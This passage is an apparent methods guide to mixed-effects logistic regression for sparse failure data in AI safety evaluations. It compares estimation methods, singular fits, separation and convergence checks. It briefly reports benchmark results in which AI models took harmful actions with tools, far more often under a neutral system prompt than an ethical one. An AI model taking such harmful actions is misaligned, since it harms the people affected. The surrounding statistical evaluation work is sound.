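| Coefficients of the three predictors | 1 | 0.74 to 0.77 | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Standard deviation between small groups | 1 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation between larger groups | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Data sets where the small groups' estimate was zero | none expected | 54% | 9% | 0% |

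The small groups averaged only 1.6 responses each, and the ordinary penalized method underestimated the variation between them by more than half. This is a severe test, but an evaluation with one or two responses per prompt has the same structure.

Theoretical results agree. Breslow and Lin (1995) studied pairs of yes-or-no outcomes, which SAS's *The GLIMMIX Procedure* describes as a worst case. When the variance between clusters is small, the bias in the coefficients is proportional to that variance under quasi-likelihood, but only to the square of that variance under the Laplace approximation.

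The bias persists in larger clusters. Nugent, Doone and Kleinman (2019), in *Bias induced by fitting GLMMs with dichotomous outcomes using penalized quasi-likelihood*, simulated medical trials with 20 to 100 clusters of 25 or 100 patients, generating 5,000 data sets for each setting. When clusters varied a lot, the method pulled treatment effects towards zero. With few small clusters, rare outcomes and little variation, it could exaggerate them instead, so an analyst can't even count on the direction of the error. Quadrature showed no clear bias. (They dropped the few data sets in which one arm of the trial had no events, so this says nothing about the sparsest cases.)

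The paper on *fullfact*, an R package for analysing breeding experiments, gives a rule of thumb against using penalized quasi-likelihood when groups have fewer than five successes each. In an AI evaluation the rarer outcome is failure, so the rule should apply to failures, and no topic in the running example has more than three. Penalized quasi-likelihood also doesn't compute a true likelihood, so two regressions fitted with it can't be compared using a likelihood-ratio test.

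### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation keeps the integral but replaces the curve inside it with a bell curve, whose area is known. Write g(u) for the logarithm of that curve, leaving out the constant 1/(σ√(2π)):

g(u) = y log p(u) + (n − y) log(1 − p(u)) − u²/(2σ²).

The computer finds the peak û, where the slope of g is zero, and measures the curvature h there, which for this regression is n × p(û)(1 − p(û)) + 1/σ². The approximate likelihood is then

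L(y) ≈ e^g(û) / (σ√h).

For a cluster with no failures in five responses, with β₀ = −3 and σ = 1.5, the peak is at û = −0.373, where the failure rate is 3.3%. The curvature is 5 × 0.033 × 0.967 + 1/2.25, or 0.605. The height e^g(û) is 0.819, so the approximation gives 0.819/(1.5 × 0.778), or 0.702. The exact value is 0.690.

The same calculation for the other counts gives the probability of one particular sequence of outcomes:

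| Failures in five responses | Clusters | Laplace | Exact | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0.702 | 0.690 | +1.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.0393 | 0.0396 | −0.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.00680 | 0.00695 | −2.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.00272 | 0.00279 | −2.5% |

The likelihood is a product over clusters, so an error of 1.8% in each of fourteen clusters inflates it by a factor of 1.018¹⁴, or about 1.28. The other six clusters offset part of this, leaving the total 17% too high. The fit only compares likelihoods at different parameter values, so a constant excess wouldn't matter, but this excess changes with β₀ and σ and therefore moves the maximum. In the running example, the Laplace fit gives an intercept of −3.13 instead of −2.99 and a σ of 1.65 instead of 1.54.

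The approximation fails when the curve isn't shaped like a bell. When there are no failures, the data rule out large positive values of u, but negative values all fit about equally well, so the curve is lopsided. If 1/√h counts as one standard deviation, the true curve is 36% lower than the bell curve at 1.73 standard deviations to the right of the peak and 20% higher at the same distance to the left.

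More responses reduce the problem because they make the peak narrower and more symmetric. For a cluster with no failures in 50 responses, the error is less than 0.2%. The problem is worse when one outcome is much more common than the other, because most clusters are then skewed in the same direction and their errors add up. The bias is also worse for yes-or-no outcomes than for counts, which provide more information per observation.

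Still, the Laplace approximation is much better than quasi-likelihood. In *A hybrid Bayesian Laplacian approach for generalized linear mixed models*, Capanu, Gönen and Begg called its performance surprisingly good for yes-or-no data in small clusters. Nugent and colleagues cite simulations by Pinheiro and Chao (2006) in which its bias was mild for coefficients but significant for variances. It is therefore more reliable for judging whether an update raised the odds of failure than for estimating σ.

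The main advantage of the Laplace approximation is that it takes little computation, because it needs only one peak and one curvature, however many random intercepts there are. The R package lme4 finds the peak with penalized iteratively reweighted least squares, as Bolker explains in the package's documentation. This algorithm resembles the cycle of working responses above, but it only locates the peak. The Laplace formula then gives the likelihood.

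### Adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature

Quadrature measures the curve at several points and takes a weighted sum. In the adaptive version, the computer centres the points on each cluster's own peak and spaces them according to its curvature:

L(y) ≈ (1/(σ√h)) × Σ wₖ × e^(g(û + xₖ/√h) + xₖ²/2).

The positions xₖ and weights wₖ come from standard tables. With one point, x = 0 and w = 1, and the formula reduces to the Laplace approximation. With three points, the positions are 0 and ±1.73, and the weights are 2/3 for the centre and 1/6 for each side. For the cluster without failures, the three exponential terms are 0.819, 0.525 and 0.979, and the weighted sum gives 0.683, which is 1% too low, so three points are only a modest improvement here. Five points give 0.690, within 0.01% of the exact value.

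Older, non-adaptive quadrature uses the same points, centred on u = 0, for every cluster. It can need many more points than adaptive quadrature, because the integrand for a large cluster with an unusual failure rate has a narrow peak that may fall between two points.

With one random intercept per cluster, using more quadrature points adds little computing time. Nugent and colleagues timed fits to 250,000 observations in 500 clusters. With lme4, the fit took 16 seconds with four points and 22 seconds with ten. SAS's quasi-likelihood method took under four seconds, but that difference rarely matters anymore.

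The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of random effects that must be integrated together, because the computer has to evaluate every combination of points. Four random effects with five points each need 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and with ten points each they need 10,000. Prompts nested in topics are manageable, since the computer can compute each prompt's integral separately at each value of the topic's intercept.

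Crossed groupings don't separate in this way. In RefusalBench, all 19 models answered the same 141 prompts, so each model's intercept affects the likelihood of its responses to every prompt, and each prompt's intercept affects the likelihood of every model's response to it. The arrangement that needs the least computation fixes all 19 model intercepts, integrates over each prompt's intercept separately, and repeats this for every combination of model intercepts. With five points per model, there would be about 19 trillion combinations. The Laplace approximation would need only the joint peak over all 160 intercepts and the curvature there, which are easy to calculate.

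This is why lme4 offers quadrature only for a single random effect per cluster and uses the Laplace approximation for all other models. Capanu and colleagues' *An assessment of estimation methods for generalized linear mixed models* likewise found that adaptive quadrature performs well but can become impractical with large numbers of random effects.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo replaces the integral with random sampling. The analyst first gives β₀ and σ prior distributions, which makes the analysis Bayesian. The computer then treats the random intercepts as further unknowns, so the running example has 22 quantities to sample. In the simplest version, it:

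1. starts with arbitrary values for all of them;
2. proposes a small random change;
3. compares the new values with the old by multiplying the probability of the data by the prior densities;
4. accepts the change if this product rises, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of new to old;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 thousands of times and discards the early part of the chain.

The remaining draws follow the joint distribution of all 22 quantities given the data. To estimate a topic's failure rate, the analyst converts β₀ + u_j to a percentage in every draw and averages the results. The spread of those percentages gives an interval that accounts for uncertainty about σ, which the earlier empirical Bayes intervals left out. Most current software uses a faster version, the No-U-Turn sampler, which follows the slope of the distribution to propose larger moves.

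Crossed effects add more quantities to sample but don't require a new kind of calculation. Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *It's Complicated* to study how feedback written by language models affected students on a programming course. Their regressions for yes-or-no outcomes had crossed random intercepts for students and exercises and used up to about 15,000 observations. They ran four chains, each with 2,000 tuning steps and 2,000 retained draws.

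Markov chain sampling takes time, and the chains must be checked for convergence. The usual check is to run several chains from different starting points and compare the variation between chains with the variation within them. The resulting ratio, R̂, should be close to 1. Sparse clusters make sampling harder because the random intercepts can take almost any value when σ is large but must all be near zero when σ is small. A chain can get stuck in the narrow region where σ is small, or fail to enter it.

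### Variational approximation

Variational methods also use a simpler distribution in place of the exact one, but they choose it by optimization. The computer gives each random intercept a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, then adjusts m and s to maximize

average log-probability of the outcomes − distance of the new distribution from Normal(0, σ²).

Both terms refer to the distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The result never exceeds the true log-likelihood. For the cluster with no failures, the best choice of roughly m = −0.57 and s = 1.23 gives a likelihood of 0.685. This is 0.8% too low, which makes the method more accurate here than Laplace but less accurate than five-point quadrature.

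Variational fits are fast even with huge numbers of random effects. But the simplest versions treat all the unknown quantities as independent, which usually makes their intervals too narrow. There is little evidence on how accurate variational fits are with sparse yes-or-no data. *Fitting Large Nonlinear Mixed Effects Models Using Variational Expectation Maximization* (2026) reports a simulation with 300 people who each answered two four-category questions at five times. The variational fit's log-likelihood was within about one unit of the Laplace fit's, and both methods recovered the true values. This is encouraging, but ten four-category responses per person contain much more information than five yes-or-no responses with almost no failures.

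*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used variational Bayes for its yes-or-no measures of what participants wrote. If a fit failed, the analysis switched to estimating equations, then to ordinary logistic regression with clustered standard errors, and finally to a penalized version. Switching methods can change the result from an odds ratio for a particular participant and question to a population-averaged odds ratio. A report that mixes methods should label each result with the method that produced it.

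### Do better integrals give better estimates?

The newest broad study, Li and Signorelli's *A Comparison of R Packages for Estimating Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2026), tested seven packages in 24 settings, with 1,000 simulated data sets per setting. Half of the settings had yes-or-no outcomes. Each data set had 50, 100 or 200 subjects, with at most three or at most nine responses per subject. Quadrature, in lme4 and GLMMadaptive, had the best accuracy and the fewest failed fits. The Laplace fits in lme4 and glmmTMB were fast but failed more often and had larger biases, especially for variances.

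Ju, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Laplace approximation, penalized quasi-likelihood, and adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for rare events and recommended Laplace over the other two methods. They simulated meta-analyses of four to ten medical trials in which 1% of control patients had the event, with 20,000 repetitions per setting. In one setting, the treatment had no effect on average, and the regression gave each trial a random baseline and a random treatment effect. The estimated odds ratio was an absurd 250 or more in 0.3% of Laplace fits, 15% of quadrature fits and 84% of quasi-likelihood fits.

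I think most of this disagreement comes from differences in the data. In Li and Signorelli's yes-or-no settings, the outcome occurred about half the time. A typical meta-analysis in Ju and colleagues' study would have had only about three events across all its control groups. With so few events, the exact likelihood can be nearly flat or keep rising as a coefficient goes to infinity, and computing it more accurately doesn't create a sensible maximum. The less accurate Laplace approximation may happen to peak at a moderate value. Ju and colleagues also used two packages, lme4 and GLMMadaptive, so some of the difference may come from their search algorithms and stopping rules.

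Having few groups also limits how accurately the model can be fitted. Newsom (2024), a handout for a university course on multilevel regression, says that Laplace and quadrature probably need at least 50 groups, preferably 100 or more, and that quadrature may have some advantage for rare outcomes and very small groups. The running example has only 20 topics, so σ would be poorly estimated even if the integrals were computed exactly. Its standard error is about 0.8, roughly seven times the shift caused by the Laplace approximation.

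### What common software does by default

Many analysts never choose a fitting method, so the software's default often determines which approximation a published result uses. Nugent and colleagues reviewed 43 recent medical trials with yes-or-no outcomes and clustered designs, and found that only four named the specific procedure used to fit the regression.

| Software | Default for logistic regression with random intercepts | Main alternative |
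|---|---|---|
| lme4 (R) | Laplace | Quadrature, for one random intercept |
| glmmTMB (R) | Laplace | None |
| GLMMadaptive (R) | Adaptive quadrature | More or fewer points |
| brms (R) | No-U-Turn sampler | Variational and other approximations |
| Bambi (Python) | No-U-Turn sampler | Variational |
| statsmodels (Python) | Laplace approximation to a Bayesian posterior | Variational |
| Stata, meglm | Adaptive quadrature with 7 points | Laplace |
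| SAS, GLIMMIX | Quasi-likelihood | Laplace or quadrature |
| SPSS (as of 2019) | Quasi-likelihood | No quadrature |

The Laplace entries for lme4 and statsmodels refer to different methods. lme4 approximates the integral over the random intercepts, then maximizes the result over β₀ and σ. statsmodels finds the values of β₀, σ and all the random intercepts that jointly maximize the posterior density, then fits a normal distribution centered on them. The two methods can give quite different values of σ when clusters are small.

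In SAS, the documented options METHOD=LAPLACE and METHOD=QUAD select the better methods. Among the Bayesian packages, Li and Signorelli found brms so slow that they ran only their simplest settings with it, while rstanarm, which uses the same sampler, converged reliably. brms is probably slower partly because it compiles a new program for each regression, which takes far longer than fitting 100 responses. This delay adds up in a simulation with thousands of data sets but hardly matters for one evaluation.

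### Checking the approximation

The easiest check is to refit the same regression with more quadrature points. In lme4, the analyst changes the argument nAGQ from 1 to 7, then to 15 or 25, and stops when the estimates no longer move. The failure rates deserve as much attention as σ, because β₀ and σ can shift together and leave the rates almost unchanged. For the running example:

| | Laplace | Quadrature, many points |
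|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −3.13 | −2.99 |
| σ | 1.65 | 1.54 |
| Failure rate of the median topic | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Average failure rate | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Topic with no failures | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Topic with three failures | 40% | 39% |

Here σ changes by 7%, but no rate changes by much more than a percentage point. An analyst could report either fit, but the quadrature fit is more accurate. If the shift were larger, the Laplace results would be unreliable and the analyst should use quadrature. The analyst should compare the estimates rather than the log-likelihoods, because lme4 omits different constants from the log-likelihood depending on the number of quadrature points.

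This check isn't available for crossed regressions. The analyst can instead refit them by Markov chain Monte Carlo with weak priors, or simulate a few hundred data sets from the fitted regression and refit the regression to each one by the original method. If the data are simulated with σ = 1.5 and the refits give an average estimate of 1.1, the original estimate is probably too low as well.

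## How do sparse data make a fit unreliable, and how can one tell?

Sparse data can make a mixed-effects logistic regression unreliable in four ways. The software may estimate σ as zero even though the clusters differ, push a coefficient towards infinity, or stop searching for the best values too early. The fourth problem is the most serious: the fit may finish without a warning and still give biased estimates or intervals that are too narrow. A table of failures by cluster and a few refits will expose most cases of the first three problems. Detecting the fourth requires simulation or a second method that rests on different assumptions.

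### When the estimate of σ is zero

A fit with σ = 0 is the simplest kind of singular fit. (In regressions with random slopes, an estimated correlation of plus or minus one is another.) Suppose that the running example's ten failures had fallen in ten different topics. For clusters with m responses each and n responses in total, moving σ slightly above zero raises the likelihood only if

sum over clusters of (failures − m × p̂)² > n × p̂(1 − p̂).

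The left side measures how much the topic totals vary, and the right side is roughly how much they would vary if all responses were independent. The actual data give 15 on the left and 9 on the right, so the estimate of σ is positive. If ten topics had one failure each, every topic would be 0.5 away from its expected count, and the left side would be only 20 × 0.25 = 5, which is less variation than expected by chance. Since σ can't be negative, its estimate would be zero and every topic would get a failure rate of 10%, as it would under the beta-binomial model.

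An estimated σ of zero doesn't show that the topics are alike. With ten failures across 20 topics of five responses each, the estimate is positive only if at least three pairs of failures share a topic, and chance can easily prevent that. If the true intercept is −3 and the true σ is 1.5, about 15% of studies of this size will estimate σ as zero. If the topics are identical, about 60% will. An estimate of zero is therefore only about four times as probable when the topics are identical as when they differ a lot.

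Many of the studies that estimate σ as zero also happen to miss the topics with the highest failure rates. With the same true values, their observed failure rate averages about 7%, below the true average of 9.7%. Setting σ to zero also makes the regression treat all 100 responses as independent, so the reported margin of error is too small.

An interval for σ is more informative than an estimate of zero. For ten failures in ten topics, the data are about six times as probable with σ = 0 as with σ = 1, and a 95% likelihood-based interval runs from 0 to just over 1. If σ were 1, the middle 95% of topics would have failure rates between about 1% and 37%. The estimated failure rate would then be 7% for a topic with no failures and 13% for a topic with one, instead of 10% for both.

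Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with real data in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. They asked 43 therapists and trainees to play clients who disclosed risk factors for suicide to the language model OLMo-2-32b. The participants marked 829 responses for five features, such as expressing empathy. The researchers then fitted a separate regression for each feature, with random intercepts for the participants and for the 35 statements they paraphrased.

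OLMo-2-32b nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek some kind of support. In the regressions for these two features, the estimated variance between statements was 0.00. In the other three regressions, where neither outcome was so rare, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.68. The zeros probably reflect the shortage of responses without these features more than any real uniformity between statements. Judd and colleagues labelled one fit singular and the other nearly singular, printed both for completeness, and rightly left them out of their conclusions.

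### Separation: coefficients that run to infinity

Separation occurs when a predictor, or a combination of predictors, perfectly divides failures from non-failures. It is complete if the division covers all the data, and quasi-complete if some responses lie exactly on the dividing line. Quasi-complete separation typically happens when every response in one category of a predictor has the same outcome.

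Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, illustrate quasi-complete separation with a survey about trips to a lake in Texas. Everyone who had paid the annual fee had visited the lake. An ordinary logistic regression gave the fee a coefficient of 15.98, so paying it multiplied the estimated odds of a visit by almost nine million. But the standard error was 603 and the p-value was 0.98. An analyst who looked only at the p-value might conclude that the fee was irrelevant and drop the best predictor in the data.

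Both numbers depend on where the software stopped searching. The same thing happens in the running example if the analyst fits an ordinary logistic regression with a separate fixed effect for each topic. A topic with no failures in five responses has the log-likelihood −5 × log(1 + e^α), where α is the topic's log-odds of failure. This keeps rising towards zero as α falls, so the coefficients for the 14 of 20 topics with no failures head towards minus infinity. The software stops when the improvements become tiny. If it stops at α = −16, the standard error is 1/√(5 × p(1 − p)), or about 1,330, and the p-value for that coefficient is about 0.99.

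A random intercept prevents this for the clusters themselves because the normal distribution makes extreme values of u improbable, which is how the mixed-effects regression could estimate a failure rate of 5% for the 14 topics. But it doesn't prevent this for the fixed effects. If eight topics concerned medicines and all ten failures were in those eight, the coefficient for "medical" would still diverge to infinity in the mixed-effects regression.

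This probably happened in Judd and colleagues' singular fit. The coefficient for statements about a past stay in a psychiatric hospital was 234, with a standard error of 6.2 million. Taken literally, that coefficient means such a statement multiplied the odds of encouragement by more than 10^100. These numbers are typical of separation, which would arise if every response to those statements contained the encouragement, though Judd and colleagues mention only the shortage of negative cases.

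The estimate of σ can also grow without limit. If two topics failed on all five prompts and the other 18 never failed, a larger σ would always fit better, because it would push every topic's rate closer to 0% or 100%. Refusals that nearly always repeat, like those Kanke recorded for GPT-5.5, come close to this pattern.

Clusters whose outcomes are all the same cause a milder problem, even when every estimate is finite. Sauter and Held (2016), in *Quasi-complete separation in random effects of binary response mixed models*, studied patients whose condition never changed during a trial. They tested integrated nested Laplace approximation, a fast method for Bayesian regressions, and found that it became less accurate as the share of such patients grew. In the running example, 70% of the clusters have outcomes that are all the same.

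The easiest check for separation is to tabulate failures by every category of every predictor and look for zeros. A table can miss separation by a combination of predictors or by a numerical predictor, such as prompt length. The R package divoRce, by Rusch and colleagues, detects these cases by linear programming and identifies the variables responsible. It covers fixed effects, so an analyst would apply it to the fixed part of a mixed-effects regression. Coefficients above about 10 in absolute value and standard errors in the hundreds are also warning signs. With separation, a likelihood-ratio test is safer than the printed p-value, because the likelihood levels off at a finite value even when the coefficient doesn't.

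### The incidental-parameter problem

Fixed effects for clusters cause a second problem, which remains even if every cluster has at least one failure. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed in 1948 that maximum likelihood can give wrong answers in arbitrarily large studies if each new cluster adds a new parameter. Each of these "incidental parameters", as they called them, is estimated from only a few observations, and its error carries over into the estimates of the parameters that all clusters share.

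The effect can be calculated exactly when each prompt has two responses. Suppose an evaluator gives each prompt once to an old version of an AI model and once to a new one, then fits a logistic regression with a fixed effect for every prompt and a coefficient β for the new version. A prompt with two failures or none gets an infinite fixed effect and does not affect the estimate of β. For a prompt with one failure, the best-fitting fixed effect makes the log-odds of failure −β/2 for the old version and +β/2 for the new one.

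Suppose 30 prompts fail only on the new version and 15 fail only on the old one. The likelihood is highest when the failure rate at log-odds β/2 equals 30/45, so β/2 = log(30/15) = log 2, and the estimated odds ratio is exp(β) = 4. Conditional logistic regression, which eliminates the fixed effects before estimating β, gives the correct estimate of 30/15 = 2. With pairs, the ordinary fit always squares the odds ratio, regardless of the number of informative prompts.

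The bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of responses per cluster, so it matters for small clusters, such as paraphrases or repeated attempts, but hardly at all for clusters with thousands of responses. A random-intercept regression avoids most of this bias by estimating a single σ instead of one parameter per cluster.

### What changes when an analyst drops failure-free models

*Lumen-bench*, the safety evaluation of models that call software tools, used fixed effects for clusters that were large enough, with about 6,480 responses from each of its 30 AI models. But Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never took a harmful action, so their coefficients would have diverged to minus infinity. The analysis therefore fitted the regression to only the other 27 models.

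Leaving out the models whose estimated failure rate is zero under every condition does not change the estimated odds ratios, because those models provide no information about how much a condition multiplies the odds of failure. The main result was that replacing a system prompt that contained ethical instructions with a neutral one multiplied the odds of a harmful action by 11.5. This figure would be the same with all 30 models in the regression.

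Averages do change, because the analyst has removed models according to their results:

| | All 30 models | The 27 models with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions, all conditions | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| With the ethical prompt | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| With the neutral prompt | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Increase | 10.9 points | 12.1 points |

Excluding the three models that never failed in this test changes the estimand from AI models of this kind to AI models that failed at least once in the test. That group is hard to define in advance and depends on the size of the test. GPT-5 mini remained in the analysis with about three harmful actions, a rate of 0.05%, and the three excluded models may fail at a similar rate. Their responses came from only 108 scenarios, so if responses to the same scenario always agreed, the upper bound on their failure rates would be 2.7%.

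Lumen-bench also reports the rates of all 30 models, so readers can recover the full average. Dropping clusters would distort the average far more in the running example. Without the 14 failure-free topics, there would be ten failures in 30 responses, a failure rate of 33% instead of 10%. An evaluator who needs averages should keep every cluster, using either random intercepts or the raw rates.

### Fits that don't converge

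Fitting software searches for the parameter values that maximize the likelihood, and lme4 then checks whether it has found a maximum. There, the slope, or gradient, should be close to zero in every direction, and the likelihood surface should curve downwards. If the surface curves much less in one direction than in another, lme4 also warns that the model is "nearly unidentifiable", meaning that very different parameter values fit almost equally well.

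Sparse data often produce such a flat direction. In the running example, the best fit has an intercept of −2.99 and a σ of 1.54. Changing them together to −4.14 and 3 makes the data only about 2.5 times less probable. The typical topic's failure rate falls from 4.8% to 1.6%, but the average rate rises only from 10% to 12%. A search that stops along this flat direction can therefore give a misleading σ but a reasonable average rate.

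A warning can also be a false alarm, caused by predictors on very different scales or by imprecise estimates of the gradient. To check, one can refit the model with other optimizers (the algorithms that carry out the search) and compare the estimates.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reanalyses GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that takes 100 school mathematics problems and creates 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. The benchmark's creators had reported that 25 language models consistently did worse on the variants, and inferred that the models lack genuine reasoning ability. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models and analysed the results using a regression with a random intercept for each original problem and its variants.

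Eight of Długosz and colleagues' regressions failed lme4's convergence checks, though none was singular. The gradients were about 0.16, some 80 times the tolerance of 0.002, and lme4 also warned that the fits were nearly unidentifiable. Five of the eight involved one language model, gemma-2-2b, so Długosz and colleagues refitted the regressions for that model with five optimizers. With the original prompt format, the coefficient for variants ranged only from −0.308 to −0.316 across optimizers. The widest range for any format was −0.278 to −0.293, which corresponds to odds ratios of 0.76 and 0.75.

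They also looked for patterns resembling separation and found nothing unusual. For gemma-2-2b, 29% of the problems had the same outcome on the original and all 50 variants, compared with 56% for gemma-2-27b-it, whose regression converged. They never fully explained the warnings, but the optimizers gave similar estimates, so the estimates were probably reliable.

Standard errors can be unreliable because the software calculates them from the curvature of the same surface. Długosz and colleagues instead used a cluster bootstrap, which drew the 100 problems at random with replacement 2,000 times and refitted the regression each time. They discarded any refit with a convergence warning. This is safe when such refits are rare, as they mostly were here, but it could bias the results if the discarded samples were the ones with the fewest failures. The change was significant for ten of the 20 models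 by the software's p-values, but for only eight by the bootstrap. The two that were no longer significant were gemma-2-2b and a model whose original fit had converged without a warning.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, kept fits that had not strictly converged. GAIA is a set of tasks for AI assistants that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace gave 139 of its questions to five AI models in three scaffolds, with up to three attempts each, and used a mixed-effects regression to test whether the scaffold's effect depends on the model. The fits' gradients were between 0.001 and 0.013, above lme4's threshold but much smaller than those of Długosz and colleagues. Starace judged the fits usable and also reported bootstrap intervals computed by resampling whole questions.

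The decision seems reasonable, because the likelihood-ratio statistics ranged from 81 to 122 on 8 degrees of freedom, and a slightly imperfect maximum couldn't account for values that large. A bigger concern is that the regression has random intercepts only for questions, so it treats an AI model's three attempts at one question in one scaffold as independent once the question's difficulty is known. If the three attempts always agreed, the smallest statistic would fall to about 27, which would still give a p-value below 0.001. The conclusion therefore holds, but the same correction might overturn a weaker result.

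### Fits that converge and are still wrong

A regression can converge without a warning and still give unreliable p-values, because convergence means only that the software found the best-fitting coefficients. In Długosz and colleagues' study, the printed p-values and the bootstrap disagreed about significance for 14 of 132 effects, and nine of those came from regressions that had converged without a warning. Some disagreements were probably borderline cases (one bootstrap p-value was 0.0495), but in 11 of the 14, only the printed p-value was significant, which suggests that the ordinary standard errors were often too small.

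Most advice on how much data a regression needs comes from simulations. In *A simulation study of sample size for multilevel logistic regression models*, Moineddin, Matheson and Glazier (2007) varied the number of groups, their size, the frequency of the outcome and the correlation within groups. With five responses per group, estimates of both the coefficients and the variances were severely biased. With 100 groups of 50, the coefficient estimates were unbiased, but the variance estimates were still slightly off and their standard errors were too small. They recommend at least 50 groups of at least 50, with larger groups for rare outcomes so that the expected number of events per group is more than one.

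The running example fails all three requirements, with 20 groups of five and an expected 0.5 failures in each. At a failure rate of 1%, meeting the last requirement alone would take more than 100 responses per topic, or more than 5,000 for 50 topics.

These minimums don't apply directly to AI evaluation. Moineddin and colleagues fitted both a random intercept and a random slope, which takes more data than fitting the intercept alone. They also judged the regressions partly by their variance estimates, but an evaluator who only wants the average failure rate can tolerate a poor estimate of σ. In the running example, the regression's average matches the raw rate even though the estimate of σ is very uncertain.

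In other respects the minimums may be too lenient. They require one expected event per group on average, but failure rates can differ enormously between prompt clusters. If the average failure rate is 12% but σ is 3, a typical topic fails only 1.6% of the time and would need more than 60 responses to produce one failure on average. Li and Signorelli's newer comparison of R packages used small groups, but it doesn't settle the question for safety tests because its yes-or-no outcome wasn't rare.

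When there are few clusters, maximum likelihood also tends to underestimate σ, because it measures the spread of the clusters around an average that it fitted to the same clusters. Linear mixed models have a standard correction, restricted maximum likelihood, but logistic ones have no direct equivalent. McNeish (2016) explains in *Estimation Methods for Mixed Logistic Models with Few Clusters* that quadrature and the Laplace approximation are accurate but keep the bias from having few clusters, whereas quasi-likelihood allows the correction but approximates the regression badly.

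For most AI evaluations, quadrature seems the better choice. In Goldstein and Rasbash's simulations, quasi-likelihood underestimated the standard deviation between very small groups by more than half, whereas the correction raises the variance by only about 5% (a factor of 20/19) in a linear model with 20 clusters. The correction would matter more with four or five clusters, though no method could estimate σ well from so few.

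Another response is to base the conclusions on a simpler analysis and use the mixed-effects regression only as a check. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, tested whether AI models edit code better when each review comment quotes the line it refers to. Seven models attempted 36 tasks 13 times with each kind of feedback. For one model, the differences in correctness between the two kinds of feedback had a within-task correlation of 0.95. The design effect was 1 + 12 × 0.95, or 12.4, so 13 repetitions of a task gave little more information than one.

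Lamberti averaged the repetitions, computed one difference per task, and compared the mean of these differences with the means obtained by randomly reversing their signs 100,000 times. This test doesn't require estimating σ and can't fail to converge. Lamberti also fitted mixed-effects models to the individual runs, but treated their p-values as nominal because the data violated the models' assumptions.

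When failures are rare, the sign test can have too few topics to detect a change, because it ignores topics whose failure rate is the same before and after an update. If only five topics changed, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 6%. Even if all five topics got worse, the difference would not be significant at the 5% level. This is better than a misleading p-value, but the evaluator should check for this limit before choosing the test.

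### Checks, in order

The cheapest checks come first, and an early one can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Tabulate the failures by cluster and by every category of every predictor. The table shows how many clusters have no failures, whether one cluster dominates, and whether a predictor separates the outcomes. If a category has no failures, its coefficient has no finite estimate, and changing the optimizer won't help. For clusters of equal size, the comparison of 15 with 9 above also predicts whether σ will be zero.

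2. Refit with several optimizers and starting values, after putting numerical predictors on similar scales. In lme4, the function allFit runs all the available optimizers. The analyst should compare the log-likelihoods and the predicted failure rates as well as the coefficients. If they agree closely, the warning was probably harmless. If one optimizer finds a clearly higher likelihood, the others stopped too early.

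3. Profile σ. The analyst fixes σ at a series of values, refits the other parameters each time, and records how far the log-likelihood falls below its maximum. Values of σ with a fall of less than 1.92 form an approximate 95% interval. For the running example:

| σ | Fall in log-likelihood | Failure rate of the median topic | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 7% | 10% |
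| 1.54 | 0 | 4.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.6% | 12% |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.7% | 13% |

The interval for σ runs from 0 to about 4.1, so these data can't establish how much the topics differ. A one-sided test of σ = 0, used because σ can't be negative, gives a p-value of about 3%, close to the 2.6% from the earlier shuffling test. In the table, the average hardly depends on σ, so it is more trustworthy than the median topic's rate, which changes by a factor of 14.

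4. Simulate from the fitted regression and refit it to each simulated data set, keeping the same clusters and numbers of responses. A few hundred repetitions are enough to show a serious bias, and a thousand give a fair estimate of coverage. The analyst should count how often σ comes out as zero, how often a coefficient becomes huge, and how often the 95% intervals contain the values used in the simulation. For the running example, the first count would be about 15%. It is best to repeat the exercise with other values inside the interval for σ, because the fitted value may itself be wrong. Simulated data also follow the normal distribution that the regression assumes, so this check can't reveal that the real clusters don't.

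5. Compare the results with a cluster-robust analysis of the same quantity. For an overall rate, that means setting the regression's average against the raw rate and its standard error. To assess an update, the analyst should compare changes in percentage points, because the two methods' odds ratios differ even when both are right. Besides a wrong distribution, a large disagreement can mean that σ varies between conditions. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both methods will underestimate the failure rate if the study contains none of the worst topics.

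## Do penalties and prior distributions repair the fit?

Penalties and priors reliably keep coefficient estimates finite and the estimate of σ above zero. They can't supply the information that sparse data lack, so the resulting estimates partly reflect the penalty or prior the analyst chose. In the running example, the estimated overall failure rate stays between 10% and 11% under every reasonable prior for σ, but the estimate for the worst topic ranges from 10% to 41%.

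### Firth's correction for infinite coefficients

In 1993 David Firth proposed a way to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood, and it turned out to cure separation as well. Instead of the log-likelihood ℓ(β), the software maximizes

ℓ(β) + ½ log det(XᵀWX).

X is the table of predictors, with one row per response, and W is a diagonal matrix with each response's p(1 − p). If a coefficient goes to infinity, the fitted probabilities approach 0 or 1, the determinant approaches zero, and the penalty falls to minus infinity. The maximum is therefore always at finite coefficients if no predictor is redundant.

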